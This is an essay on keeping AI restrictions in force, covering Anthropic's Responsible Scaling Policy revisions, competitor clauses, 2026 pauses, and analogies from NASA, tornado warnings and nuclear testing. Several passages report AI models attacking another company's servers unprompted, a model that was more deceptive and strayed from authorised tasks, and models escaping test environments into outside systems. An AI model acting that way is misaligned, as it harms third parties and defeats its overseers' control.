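| March 2020 | Failed to agree, and the powers lapsed |

The two temporary powers let investigators follow a suspect from one phone to another and demand business records. Most of the emergency law became permanent in less than five years, and Congress then extended the rest six times. This suggests that an expiry date alone rarely ends a measure.

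The 2015 renewal was different because legislators had new information. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, revealed that the agency was using the power over business records to collect data on most Americans' phone calls. An official privacy board reported in 2014 that it had found no case in which the programme had made a concrete difference to an investigation of a threat to the United States. A federal appeals court ruled in May 2015 that the law did not permit the programme. The powers were about to expire, so Congress had to vote, and it ended the bulk collection. If there had been no deadline, supporters of the programme could have tried to keep reform off the agenda. Congress would probably have passed another routine extension without the leak and the report.

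The 2020 lapse is less encouraging than it looks. The powers expired because the House and the Senate, which had each passed a renewal, could not agree on the details. Nobody had shown that the country no longer needed the powers, and investigators could keep using them in cases that had begun earlier.

For the held model, the parties could allow one renewal of a 14-day holding measure, but only if the evaluators first publish what they have learned since it began. A third period would need the same agreement as a new lasting restriction, and neither party could tie that decision to another. Letting the measure lapse would be less risky than letting the whole arrangement lapse, because the model would return to its 100 vetted users rather than to the public.

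## Withstanding competitive and political pressure

Ministers stop asking about the restricted model a few weeks after the clinics reopen, but the owner's investors ask about it every quarter. The owner promised to keep the model restricted when doing so cost little. Each month of restriction costs the owner sales, and the promise becomes more expensive to keep as the rival catches up.

### Promises that become costly when they fall due

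Economists call this problem time inconsistency. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described it in a 1977 paper. In one of their examples, a government wants to keep people from living on a flood plain, so it announces that it will never build dams there. Once people have built houses there anyway, protecting the houses is better than letting them flood, so the government builds the dams. People can predict this, so the announcement doesn't stop them from building. The government's aims stay the same and it learns nothing new, but its best choice changes because the houses are already there.

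A safety pledge can fail in the same way, because many of its benefits arrive before the developer has to act on it. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that many recruits joined Anthropic because of a responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they did so, and says those companies then take more interest in the practice. A developer that drops such a practice after three years has already had three years of work from the people it attracted.

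Suppose the owner of a contained model pledges to stop training the next version if tests show a dangerous capability before the safeguards are ready. The pledge brings in $30 million from customers who value caution, and there is a one-in-five chance that the owner will have to pause. A pause would cost $100 million, with $30 million in delayed sales and $70 million from customers lost to the rival. Making and keeping the pledge is therefore worth $10 million on average ($30 million − 0.2 × $100 million), so the owner can sincerely make it.

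When the pledge falls due, however, the owner already has the 30. Pausing costs 100, while breaking the pledge costs only 40 in lost trust, because the owner can say that the test results were ambiguous. The owner therefore breaks it. If customers expect this, they won't pay for the pledge, and the owner loses a deal worth 10 that it could have made if someone had been able to enforce the pledge.

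| What else is in place | Cost of keeping the pledge | Cost of breaking it | What the owner does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 40 | Breaks it |
| An outside reviewer announces that the model has crossed the threshold | 100 | 110 | Keeps it |
| A law with a fine of 80, always enforced | 100 | 120 | Keeps it |
| The same law, enforced half the time | 100 | 80 | Breaks it |
| The rival pauses too, and stays paused whatever the owner does | 30 | A gain of 30 | Breaks it |
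| The rival pauses too, but restarts within weeks of a breach | 30 | 35 | Keeps it |

With a reviewer, the owner keeps the pledge because it can no longer explain away a breach. An undeniable breach would lose the owner 110 in trust, but that figure depends on how worried customers and the public are that year. After three quiet years it might be 60, and the owner would break the pledge even though the capability is as dangerous as before.

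If the rival promises to pause too, the owner loses much less by pausing because it no longer loses customers. But cheating also becomes more attractive, because the owner could take customers worth 70 from a rival that has stopped. The promise therefore helps only if the rival would discover a breach quickly and respond.

Legislators can repeal laws under the same pressure. Governments face a similar temptation over interest rates, because cheap credit is popular before an election and the inflation comes later. Many, including Britain's in 1997, have given the decision to an independent central bank. Rich countries with more independent central banks had lower inflation in the decades after the Second World War, although voters' dislike of inflation may explain both. The parties involved in containing the model could likewise give its evaluators fixed terms and their own budget. A minister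 who wanted a different answer would then have to overrule them in public.

### Anthropic's pledge, 2023 to 2025

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy shows what happens to such a pledge over several years. Anthropic (2023) wrote the first version for catastrophes that a model directly causes, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. For each level of capability, it required a set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level or ASL. If the company couldn't put the next set in place before a model needed it, it would pause development and deployment. The company defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail and left the higher levels largely blank, intending to fill them in later.

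According to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". The policy's example was a bad actor developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, in a situation where AI could help stop it.

The second version, in October 2024, made the exception much broader, but only in a footnote. Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. It would then also invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate. Yet Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) still opened by describing the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards, which most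 readers would have taken as a firm promise.

Anthropic also admitted some small lapses in the October 2024 entry of its public log of the policy (Anthropic, 2026). It had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. The company extended the interval between tests from three months to six, and concluded that it needed more flexibility and better tracking of its compliance.

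The policy's most important success came in May 2025, when Anthropic activated the ASL-3 safeguards, which are mainly meant to stop people with modest resources from using a model to make chemical or biological weapons. They include filters on both users' requests and the model's answers. Anthropic was not certain that its models had crossed the threshold, but it acted as if they had. It later said that having to comply with the policy had pushed it to build better filters, at a reasonable cost to the company.

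The log also shows that on 14 May, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders or insiders working for a foreign state. Previously, the standard had excluded only the most sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. Anthropic called this a minor revision, and the broader exclusion may have been sensible. But when a developer redefines a standard in the month it takes effect, outsiders have good reason to suspect that the developer could not meet the old one.

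### Why Anthropic dropped the pledge

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which no longer included the commitment to pause. Karnofsky, who had helped to develop if-then commitments, led the rewrite. Anthropic (2026) put much of the blame for the change on the thresholds, which were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models now passed most of the quick biology tests, which could no longer show whether the risk was low or high, so the company supported a long laboratory trial. The trial's results were also ambiguous, and more powerful models were available before such studies finished.

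Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act. Its own uncertainty weakened that case, and so did the political climate, since governments were prioritizing competitiveness and growth. The higher safety levels would also have required protection that no company could achieve alone. RAND had judged that security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community. Anthropic could have set easy requirements for the levels it had left blank, but said this would go against the spirit of the policy.

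Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) warned that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. The company conceded that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

The old policy also discouraged honesty. If declaring that a model has reached a threshold means expensive safeguards or a pause, the developer has a reason to decide that it hasn't. Anthropic faced such a decision on 10 February, when it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. If the model had crossed that threshold, Anthropic would have had to publish a case explaining how it had dealt with the risk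 of a model pursuing the wrong goals. It published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed the threshold and kept only a higher one, for a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one.

Nothing in this sequence shows bad faith, and the voluntary report counts in Anthropic's favour. But a company has an incentive to deny reaching a threshold when it both bears the resulting burden and judges whether the threshold has been reached. Anthropic responded by reducing the burden. It could instead have let outsiders make the judgement, which would have kept the pledge meaningful, although it argued that no well-established organisation yet existed for broad outside review.

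Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. For instance, Anthropic will keep safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3, but it now only recommends security against theft by states. The company also promised two new kinds of document. A roadmap sets public, nonbinding safety goals, and a risk report every three to six months assesses the overall danger from its models, including some it uses only internally.

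Anthropic has since revised the policy several times, but none of the changes it logged in April and May restored the pledge. Version 3.1, in April, clarified that the company could still pause whenever it thought that appropriate. Version 3.2, later that month, let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company's public mission, request outside review of risk reports and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3, in May, revised the threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July and kept the appendix of commitments related to competitors.

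### The charge of a broken promise

Critics accused Anthropic of letting people believe in a promise it would not keep. The company responds that the footnote had made every commitment conditional since 2024. Williams and Freund, of the AI policy research centre GovAI, accept that the footnote mattered but say Anthropic gave the impression of a binding commitment and failed to correct it.

The footnote is a weaker defence than it looks, because a carefully worded exception restrains a company very little if the company can replace the whole policy at any time. Anthropic rewrote its policy instead of using the footnote. To lower its safeguards under the footnote, it would have had to point to a rival that had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. It could rewrite the policy without any such evidence. The new version also took effect on the day it was announced,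 so nobody had time to respond.

On the other hand, Anthropic removed its pledge to pause before it had to choose between keeping and breaking it. Customers, staff and governments learned in February 2026 that they shouldn't count on a pause, which was better than finding out when a dangerous model was ready. Kydland and Prescott's flood-plain government would also do less harm if it admitted early that it would build the dams.

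Williams and Freund compare three courses that Anthropic could have taken.

| Course | Main drawback |
|---|---|
| Keep the pledge and pause when it falls due | Anthropic falls behind and, in its own view, can do less for safety |
| Keep the pledge and use the competitor clause | Anthropic has a reason to argue that its model adds little risk, even if it adds a lot |
| Drop the pledge, explain why and publish more about the risks | Anthropic is more likely to release a model whose risks are unacceptable |

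They disliked the change at first but came to prefer the third course, because honesty about constraints seemed better than a commitment the company wouldn't follow. It also reassured them that the change hadn't weakened any existing safeguard. They still worried that other companies would copy the weaker commitments without the new reports, and that Anthropic would mostly be evaluating its own work.

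The comparison is useful but somewhat generous to the third course. Dropping the pledge did not remove the temptation to play down a model's added risk. Under version 3.0, Anthropic may still decide to go ahead partly because a model adds little to the risk other companies' models already create. The board and the trust must then approve the risk report, which is a real check, but both are part of the company's own governance.

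Anthropic could also have taken a middle course by keeping a pause of fixed length, such as 60 days, while outside reviewers examined the model and governments decided whether to act. In the payoff example, a pause that lowered the payoff by 35 instead of 100 would be better than a breach that lowered it by 40, even with no law or reviewer. Williams and Freund suggest smaller binding promises, such as minimum spending on the roadmap's goals or a board vote before releasing any model above a certain capability.

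### Clauses about competitors

OpenAI's equivalent of Anthropic's policy, the Preparedness Framework, has contained a competitor clause since April 2025. The clause can be compared with those in the three main versions of Anthropic's policy.

| Policy | Condition | What the developer may or will do | Attached duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | A reckless actor is about to cause a global catastrophe, and AI could help to stop it | Loosen its own restrictions | None beyond the strict condition |
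| Anthropic, 2024 | A rival passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | Lower its own safeguards | Press the US government to regulate |
| OpenAI, 2025 | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Adjust its own requirements | Confirm that the risk has changed, say so publicly, avoid adding meaningfully to it, and stay more protective than the rival |
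| Anthropic, 2026 | Rivals adopt strong safeguards, or Anthropic has a clear lead | Adopt stronger safeguards | Try to match a rival's better safeguards if the cost is comparable |

OpenAI's condition is easier to check than Anthropic's 2024 condition, because everybody can see a release, while a claim that a rival is "about to" pass a threshold is a forecast. It also matches the danger better, because a rival that is only approaching the threshold has not yet given attackers anything.

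Both clauses let the least careful developer influence everyone else. Suppose safeguards are rated from 0 to 10, two careful developers are at 8, and a third releases a dangerous model with safeguards at 2. Each careful developer could drop to 3 and still be more protective than the third. OpenAI's duty not to add meaningfully to the overall risk should prevent most of that drop, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met the duty.

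Anthropic used to begin with strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals didn't match them. Under its 2026 policy, it begins with weaker safeguards and raises them if rivals do. Because it starts with the weaker safeguards, it doesn't need an excuse to loosen them. But two companies with this policy could each wait for the other to raise its safeguards, so one has to act first.

The held model's terms already require the evaluators to confirm that an outsider's model is equivalent before the developers may respond to it freely. The evaluators could also check that the outsider's model lacks safeguards, and the owner could then loosen only the restrictions that its release had made pointless. For example, the owner might let more hospitals use the held model but keep the same protection against theft of its weights.

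### The shift in autumn 2026

Within seven months of dropping its pledge, Anthropic was asking the whole industry to slow down. In September, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for changing his mind about how much caution was enough. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was that in July, OpenAI's models had attacked the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company, without being asked to. Amodei feared that in 6 to 12 months a similar group of AI agents could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

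The public was also more worried. The researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* credits the resignation with making safety a mainstream concern. According to Digital Market Reports, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left the company by early October, calling its culture "broken". In an AP-NORC poll published on 8 October, 64 percent of American adults said that AI was developing too fast. One poll can't show how much the resignations changed opinion, especially as people had also been reading about AI systems breaking into other companies' computers.

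In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan describe an open letter in which more than 1,300 employees of American AI companies asked government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research. The leaders of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly backed Amodei's September proposal, and OpenAI joined Anthropic in promising to admit outside evaluators. But President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and President Xi called the proposal a "Cold War playbook".

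Reuters reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

The payoff example suggests why companies found restraint easier in the autumn than in February. When the public is alarmed, looking careless does a company more harm, and a pause puts it at less of a disadvantage if rivals are also slowing down. But the danger had probably grown as well, since the models were more capable and had attacked real systems. Because the alarm and the evidence grew together, nobody can tell from these decisions how the companies would have reacted to the evidence alone. Their restraint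 will be tested when the public loses interest while the models are still dangerous.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted to improve its security and the model's alignment, and would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with them by then. As an experiment, it would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making later models more capable. Work on safety and security was exempt.

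La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* quotes Amodei as saying that neither a security incident nor a credible concern about one had caused the delay. But NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that Anthropic's filing for a stock market listing in October had revealed that four of its models had got out of test environments and into outside computer systems. The company blamed a test environment left connected to the internet. Amodei's statement can still be true, because the filing gave a different reason for the delay, which was to protect the model's weights and the company's other secrets from theft.

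Anthropic had already disclosed part of the delay in the filing, telling investors that it had put off training a new model for more than a month and warning that such pauses could cost revenue and leave the company behind. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi took the filing to mean that Anthropic would accept outside evaluators on its own but would go no further unless the rest of the industry did. The November measures went a little further than that.

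Outsiders can do little to check Anthropic's dates. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company had seen the original November date, and that Anthropic alone will decide when the work is good enough. Even this critic believes the company moved something, because a false statement in a listing document carries legal risk. Outside evaluators could confirm the dates if they had enough access. Researchers from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, had already examined Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. But Zvi reports that AI companies have not given evaluators the full access of an employee, partly to protect their intellectual property.

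Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives estimates from the AI Futures Project's model of how AI could speed up its own development. In the model, postponing the pretraining run delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because the rest of Anthropic's research continues. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The 14-day wait would have a larger effect if the company maintained it throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, delaying the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks.

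Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. The delays are short because researchers can keep using the previous AI model during the wait, and it is only slightly worse than the new one. All these figures depend on one group's assumptions about how much AI speeds up research, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

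Amodei calls six weeks "substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks may be a large part of a company's lead and still make very little difference to when dangerous AI arrives, which is what Lifland is measuring. It is also far less than the extra year or two that Amodei had said in September could greatly reduce the risk. A delay can be useful without slowing anything down if it gives a company time to put protections against theft of a model's weights in place before the model exists. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic was moving sensitive training to isolated computers and had fixed more than 18,000 internal security weaknesses. The two-to-three-day estimate doesn't include any protection from that work.

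### The share price on 30 November

Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, to $106.45, according to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI. The rise alone doesn't establish that investors reward caution. If they did, a pause would cost companies less than they fear, and the pressure to break a pledge would be weaker.

One day's price can't support that conclusion. The index company MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the close of trading that day, so funds that copy those indexes had to buy the shares. CFi.CN's *AI安全框架与MSCI纳入提振Anthropic股价* (2026) also mentions favourable new ratings from several banks and bargain hunting after an earlier fall. EconoTimes' *ANT Climbs as MSCI’s Dec. 1 Anthropic Addition Approaches* (2026) reports that the shares had already gained about 11 percent the previous Friday, before the essay came out. They had been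 trading for less than two weeks, which was too short a time to show how much the price normally moved in a day.

To judge how investors saw the delay, an analyst would need to know how much the shares would have risen without the essay. A rise of 10 percent would mean that investors welcomed the delay, and 20 percent would mean that they disliked it. Tech Trenches goes too far in concluding that the market did not see the six-week delay as a cost, since other buying could easily have hidden a modest cost. Still, the rise makes it unlikely that the new parts of the announcement caused a very large loss. The delay itself had been in the listing document for a month, so investors may have allowed for it before they bought any shares.

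### Which decisions followed a criterion set in advance

| Decision | Criterion in place beforehand | Who judged whether it was met |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic activates ASL-3 safeguards, May 2025 | A written capability threshold, which the company could not rule out having crossed | Anthropic |
| Anthropic drops the pause pledge, February 2026 | A competitor clause, but the situation it described had not arisen | Nobody, because Anthropic rewrote the policy |
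| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | The company's standards for alignment tests | OpenAI |
| Anthropic delays pretraining, autumn 2026 | No stated threshold, and no stated test for restarting | Anthropic |
| Anthropic adopts the 14-day wait, November 2026 | None for adopting it, but a fixed rule for each new frontier model from then on | Anthropic |

The two decisions that followed a criterion most closely both made things safer, and in both cases the company could manage the safeguard or the delay. ASL-3 placed a reasonable burden on Anthropic, and OpenAI had another model ready within two months. These cases are encouraging, but they don't show that either company would follow a criterion that required it to give up its lead.

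The six-week delay is not objectionable merely because no rule required it. If Anthropic had waited for a written threshold, it would have started training in November with security that it considered inadequate. A company also needs less justification for accepting a cost itself than for imposing a risk on others. But Anthropic has not stated a test for ending the delay. In January it will have expensive computers ready, competitors a few months away and shareholders who have read its warning about lost revenue, so "satisfied" may come to mean whatever it has achieved by then. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that Amodei presented all these measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

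Amodei wants legislation that would let a government agency block the training or release of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety, and would make every leading developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next. Williams and Freund had said in the spring that Anthropic's own argument required this kind of regulation. A law would deal with both costs in the payoff example by punishing breaches and binding rivals too. But Amodei proposed no figures for the thresholds, and Congress would have to pass the law against the wishes of a president who had just rejected a slowdown.

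Until then, a developer can at least write down how its own pause will end. If the held model's owner postponed a training run to improve security, it could announce that the run would begin only after an outside team had spent 300 hours trying and failing to copy a dummy set of weights. The team would publish the result, and if the owner started the run without that result, it would have to explain why in public. The announcement would require almost no sacrifice on the day the pause began, when the owner would be most willing to make it.

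## Keeping the arrangement working through long quiet periods

After three years without an incident, the held model's owner still reports its lost sales every quarter, but nobody can report the attacks the restriction prevented. Suppose the restriction costs $24 million a year, and that without it there would be a one-in-ten chance each year of an attack costing $500 million. The restriction then prevents an average of $50 million in losses a year, so it is worth keeping. But the accounts show only the $24 million cost, because in nine years out of ten no attack would have happened anyway, and in the tenth the restriction prevents it.

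Voters react in much the same way. In 2009 the political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared federal disaster spending in American counties with presidential election results from 1988 to 2004. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief after a disaster but not for spending on preparation, although the researchers estimated that a dollar of preparation saved about $15 in later damage.

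### How exceptions became normal at NASA

Success also changes what the people inside an organisation think is safe. On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed to stop hot gas from escaping through a joint in one of the booster rockets. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how NASA came to approve the launch and found that engineers had known about damaged O-rings for years and that nobody had hidden it. They had come to accept the damage through a series of decisions that each seemed reasonable. Vaughan calls this the normalisation of deviance.

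Under the original design, hot gas was not supposed to damage the O-rings at all. When engineers first found erosion, they ran tests, thought they understood the cause, and found no erosion on the next flight. After more damage, NASA waived the requirements for the O-rings because the backup ring had always held, according to Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy*. A little erosion was now acceptable, and engineers compared the next, slightly worse case with the erosion they had already accepted instead of with the original design.

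Vaughan, in *System Effects*, explains why the warnings didn't stop the flights. Flights with damage alternated with flights without it, so the latest repair seemed to have worked. Some damage happened in conditions so unusual that nobody expected it again, while other damage became so frequent that it seemed normal. The engineers weren't reckless. NASA grounded the shuttle for obvious threats such as a cracked fuel duct, and its staff believed that following all the rules had made each flight safe.

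The held model's audits could drift in the same way. The terms require an audit every 90 days, but one year the auditors are busy, so the regulator accepts 99 days and nothing goes wrong. If the regulator allows each new request to exceed the last accepted interval by 10 percent, the interval can reach 193 days after eight exceptions. Applying the 10 percent to the original 90 days each time would keep the interval to 99 days at most.

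A register of exceptions would have made NASA's gradual acceptance of O-ring damage visible. The presidential commission on the Challenger accident found no record of waivers or launch constraints for the O-rings. It also found that NASA tracked only anomalies outside the range of earlier flights, so damage was no longer tracked once it became familiar.

NASA also needed a record of the flights without O-ring damage. Challenger launched at 36 degrees Fahrenheit. The night before, engineers worried about the cold, but they looked mainly at the temperatures of flights with damage, which showed no clear pattern. The commission later looked at every earlier flight and found that O-rings had shown heat damage on three of the 20 launches at 66 degrees or warmer and on all four colder launches.

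NASA hired more safety staff after the accident and then cut them again as its budget shrank. Vaughan writes that the growing number of successful flights made these cuts seem legitimate. In 2003 a piece of insulating foam damaged the shuttle Columbia's wing during launch, and the shuttle broke up on its return, killing another seven people. Foam had been coming loose for years, and managers had learned to accept that too. The investigators found that NASA's safety offices still got their money from the activities they oversaw, and recommended a technical authority with its own funding and no responsibility for schedules or costs.

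Vaughan acknowledges that hindsight draws attention to what came before an accident, and that the mistakes NASA avoided after 1986 tend to be forgotten. We can't tell from two accidents how many accepted exceptions were harmless. A growing list of exceptions is therefore a reason to compare each one with the original terms, but not proof that the system has become dangerous.

### Whether false alarms reduce compliance

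In a year without an attack, the quarterly tests of the held model may still raise a false alarm, and people may then take the next alarm less seriously. Much of the evidence on this "cry wolf" effect comes from American tornado warnings, about three-quarters of which are false alarms.

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared tornado casualties from 1986 to 2004 in parts of the United States with different false-alarm rates, controlling for other influences such as the tornado's strength and how early the warning came. Where the share of warnings that were false alarms was one standard deviation higher, tornadoes killed 12 to 29 percent more people and injured 14 to 32 percent more. The result held when they drew the areas and periods differently. But they didn't measure whether people ignored warnings, so some other difference between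 the areas might explain part of the increase.

In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) asked people within a month of a tornado warning what they had done in response. People in counties with more false alarms did less to protect themselves. By the study's estimates, when a county's share of false alarms was 10 percentage points higher, a resident's odds of taking any protective action were about 18 percent lower. But people had little idea how common false alarms were. Nearly two-thirds rated their frequency at 1 or 2 out of 10, although more than half of the warnings in most areas were false, so it is unclear how the false alarms changed their behaviour.

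Other research finds little or no effect. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States and found that the share of false alarms in a person's county did not predict whether they took protective action. People who thought false alarms were common were more likely to act. But the counties differed too little for a strong test. The average share of false alarms was nearly 88 percent, and about 30 percent of participants lived where every warning in the previous five years had been false.

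In an experiment by LeClerc and Joslyn, people decided whether to salt roads before a possible frost. When the share of false alarms rose from 64 to 68 percent, they trusted the advice less and followed it less often, according to Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015). The effect was moderate, and Lim and colleagues report that lowering the share of false alarms did not significantly improve compliance.

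Frequent false alarms probably reduce compliance somewhat, but the evidence doesn't suggest that a few will make everyone stop listening. When American forecasters raised the threshold for warnings to avoid false alarms, they missed more tornadoes, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*. Simmons and Sutter had found that false alarms and warning time affected casualties about equally, which suggests that forecasters can't save lives just by trading one for the other.

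Explaining false alarms is more promising. When Trainor and colleagues asked people what a false alarm was, 41 percent described a reasonable warning about something that didn't happen, and 35 percent described a warning without good cause. The National Weather Service had no procedure for telling the public that a warning had been false, or why. Victoria University of Wellington's *As communities face more frequent hazard warnings, we need better systems* (2026) reports that the wider research finds false alarms generally don't make people less likely to respond if they understand the basis for the warning. People are less forgiving of faulty equipment. Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* describes how a dam siren in Carnation, Washington, kept going off by mistake. Each time, the mayor drove to the evacuation site and found that nobody else was coming.

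The held model's evaluators should therefore publish a report on every false alarm within two weeks, giving the test result, their reasons for acting on it and the retest result. They should also classify the alarm as a normal error of an imperfect test or an avoidable mistake, such as a badly built replica. Once a year, they can compare the rate of normal errors with the rate they predicted at the start. If it is far higher, the test needs repair.

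Tornado studies apply only loosely here, because the owner can cut off users without their cooperation. A loss of trust would matter more among the hospital managers the parties ask to speed up repairs after an alarm and the ministers who pay for the tests.

### The American nuclear test moratorium

The United States has relied on routine to refrain from nuclear explosive testing for 34 years. Its last test was in September 1992, shortly before Congress imposed a nine-month moratorium. President Clinton continued the moratorium after the law no longer required it, according to the Heritage Foundation's *The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty and U.S. Nuclear Disarmament*. In 1996 the United States signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which prohibits nuclear explosions of any size, but the Senate rejected it in 1999. The treaty is still not in force because nine states that must ratify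 it have not. As a signatory, the United States must not act against the treaty's purpose, but in practice each president has had to choose to continue the moratorium.

On 11 August 1995, Clinton announced his support for a complete ban on nuclear testing, with conditions. He promised stronger monitoring of other countries, a programme for maintaining warheads without testing them, support for the weapons laboratories, and continued readiness to test. He also ordered a yearly certification of the stockpile (Clinton, 1995, *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*).

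President Clinton specified what would make him consider testing nuclear weapons again (The White House, 1995). The secretaries of defence and energy would have to tell him that they could no longer certify a high level of confidence in the safety or reliability of a weapon type critical to deterrence. They would take advice from the heads of the weapons laboratories, the commander of US Strategic Command and the Nuclear Weapons Council, a joint body of the two departments. Clinton would then consult Congress and use the test ban treaty's "supreme national interest" clause.

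Congress later wrote a yearly assessment into law. The laboratory directors and the Strategic Command commander each assess the weapons and send their findings through the two secretaries to the president and Congress, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests*. According to Rusten (2026), the secretaries have certified every year since 1996 that the country has no scientific, technical or military need to resume explosive tests. Rusten's paper, *Preserving the Moratorium on Explosive Nuclear Weapons Testing*, was written for an arms control project that wants the moratorium to continue.

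The required lead time for a nuclear test has changed less than some legislators wanted. A 1993 presidential directive required the Energy Department to be able to test within two to three years. In 2002 Congress asked for plans to test in as little as six months, and the department recommended 18, according to the Arms Control Association. But the Department of Energy's *Nuclear Test Readiness* (2011) still lists the requirement as two to three years. A later presidential memorandum requires the department to be able to conduct a test with limited measuring equipment within three years, and officials have warned that laws and regulations could cause delays, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Introducing Certification of Technical Necessity for Resumption of Nuclear Explosive Testing*.

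### The dispute since October 2025

On 29 October 2025 President Trump posted that he had told the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. President Putin had just announced tests of two delivery systems, a nuclear-powered cruise missile and torpedo, which involved no nuclear explosions. Four days after Trump's post, Energy Secretary Chris Wright said the American tests would not involve nuclear explosions either, according to Fortune (2025). Putin told his military to develop options for testing, while his spokesman said Russia would test only if the United States did. China said it was keeping its own moratorium. That October the United States also voted for the first time against the yearly UN resolution supporting the treaty. It was the only country to vote against it, while 168 voted in favour.

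In February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's under secretary for arms control, accused China of a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020. He said China had hidden it by decoupling, which muffles the shock waves an explosion sends through the ground. China called the accusation a lie. Rusten reports that the treaty's monitoring network recorded two very small seismic events that day, 12 seconds apart. The network can identify explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, and these events were far smaller, so its data could not show what caused them. Inspectors could visit the site only if the treaty were in force.

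DiNanno told senators in March that the government had not decided what a testing programme would look like, but that not testing put the United States at an "intolerable" disadvantage, according to Newsmax's *State Dept* (2026). On 30 September the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the country's warheads, set off a chemical explosion underground in Nevada. The agency described the explosion as a way to improve detection of small nuclear tests (NNSA, 2026). KTNV's *Nevada test site experiment develops tools to counter 'decoupled' nuclear blasts* links the explosion to the accusation against China.

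By then the moratorium on nuclear explosions had lasted 34 years, but outside oversight of the Nevada site was weakening. *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* (Neugeboren, 2026) reports that a federal safety board told Congress over the summer that officials had denied it unredacted reports, schedules of highly hazardous activities and operational databases. The board works to prevent accidents, not to look for forbidden tests, so this isn't evidence of a violation. It is still a warning sign, because every state with an active test site needs others to believe what it says about the work there. Rusten suggests installing neutron detectors at the sites, which could show whether an experiment had produced a nuclear chain reaction.

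### Two readings of test readiness

Supporters of the 1995 safeguards could argue that readiness made the ban acceptable to people who feared that untested warheads would decay. The Los Angeles Times editorial *Inching Toward Global Ban on Nuclear Testing* presented the safeguards at the time as an answer to worries about American security. Later presidents who opposed the treaty kept the moratorium. However, Spring (1995), in *Will America Remain a Nuclear Power?*, called Clinton's decision a major step towards the United States losing its nuclear weapons, and the Senate rejected the treaty even with the safeguards in place.

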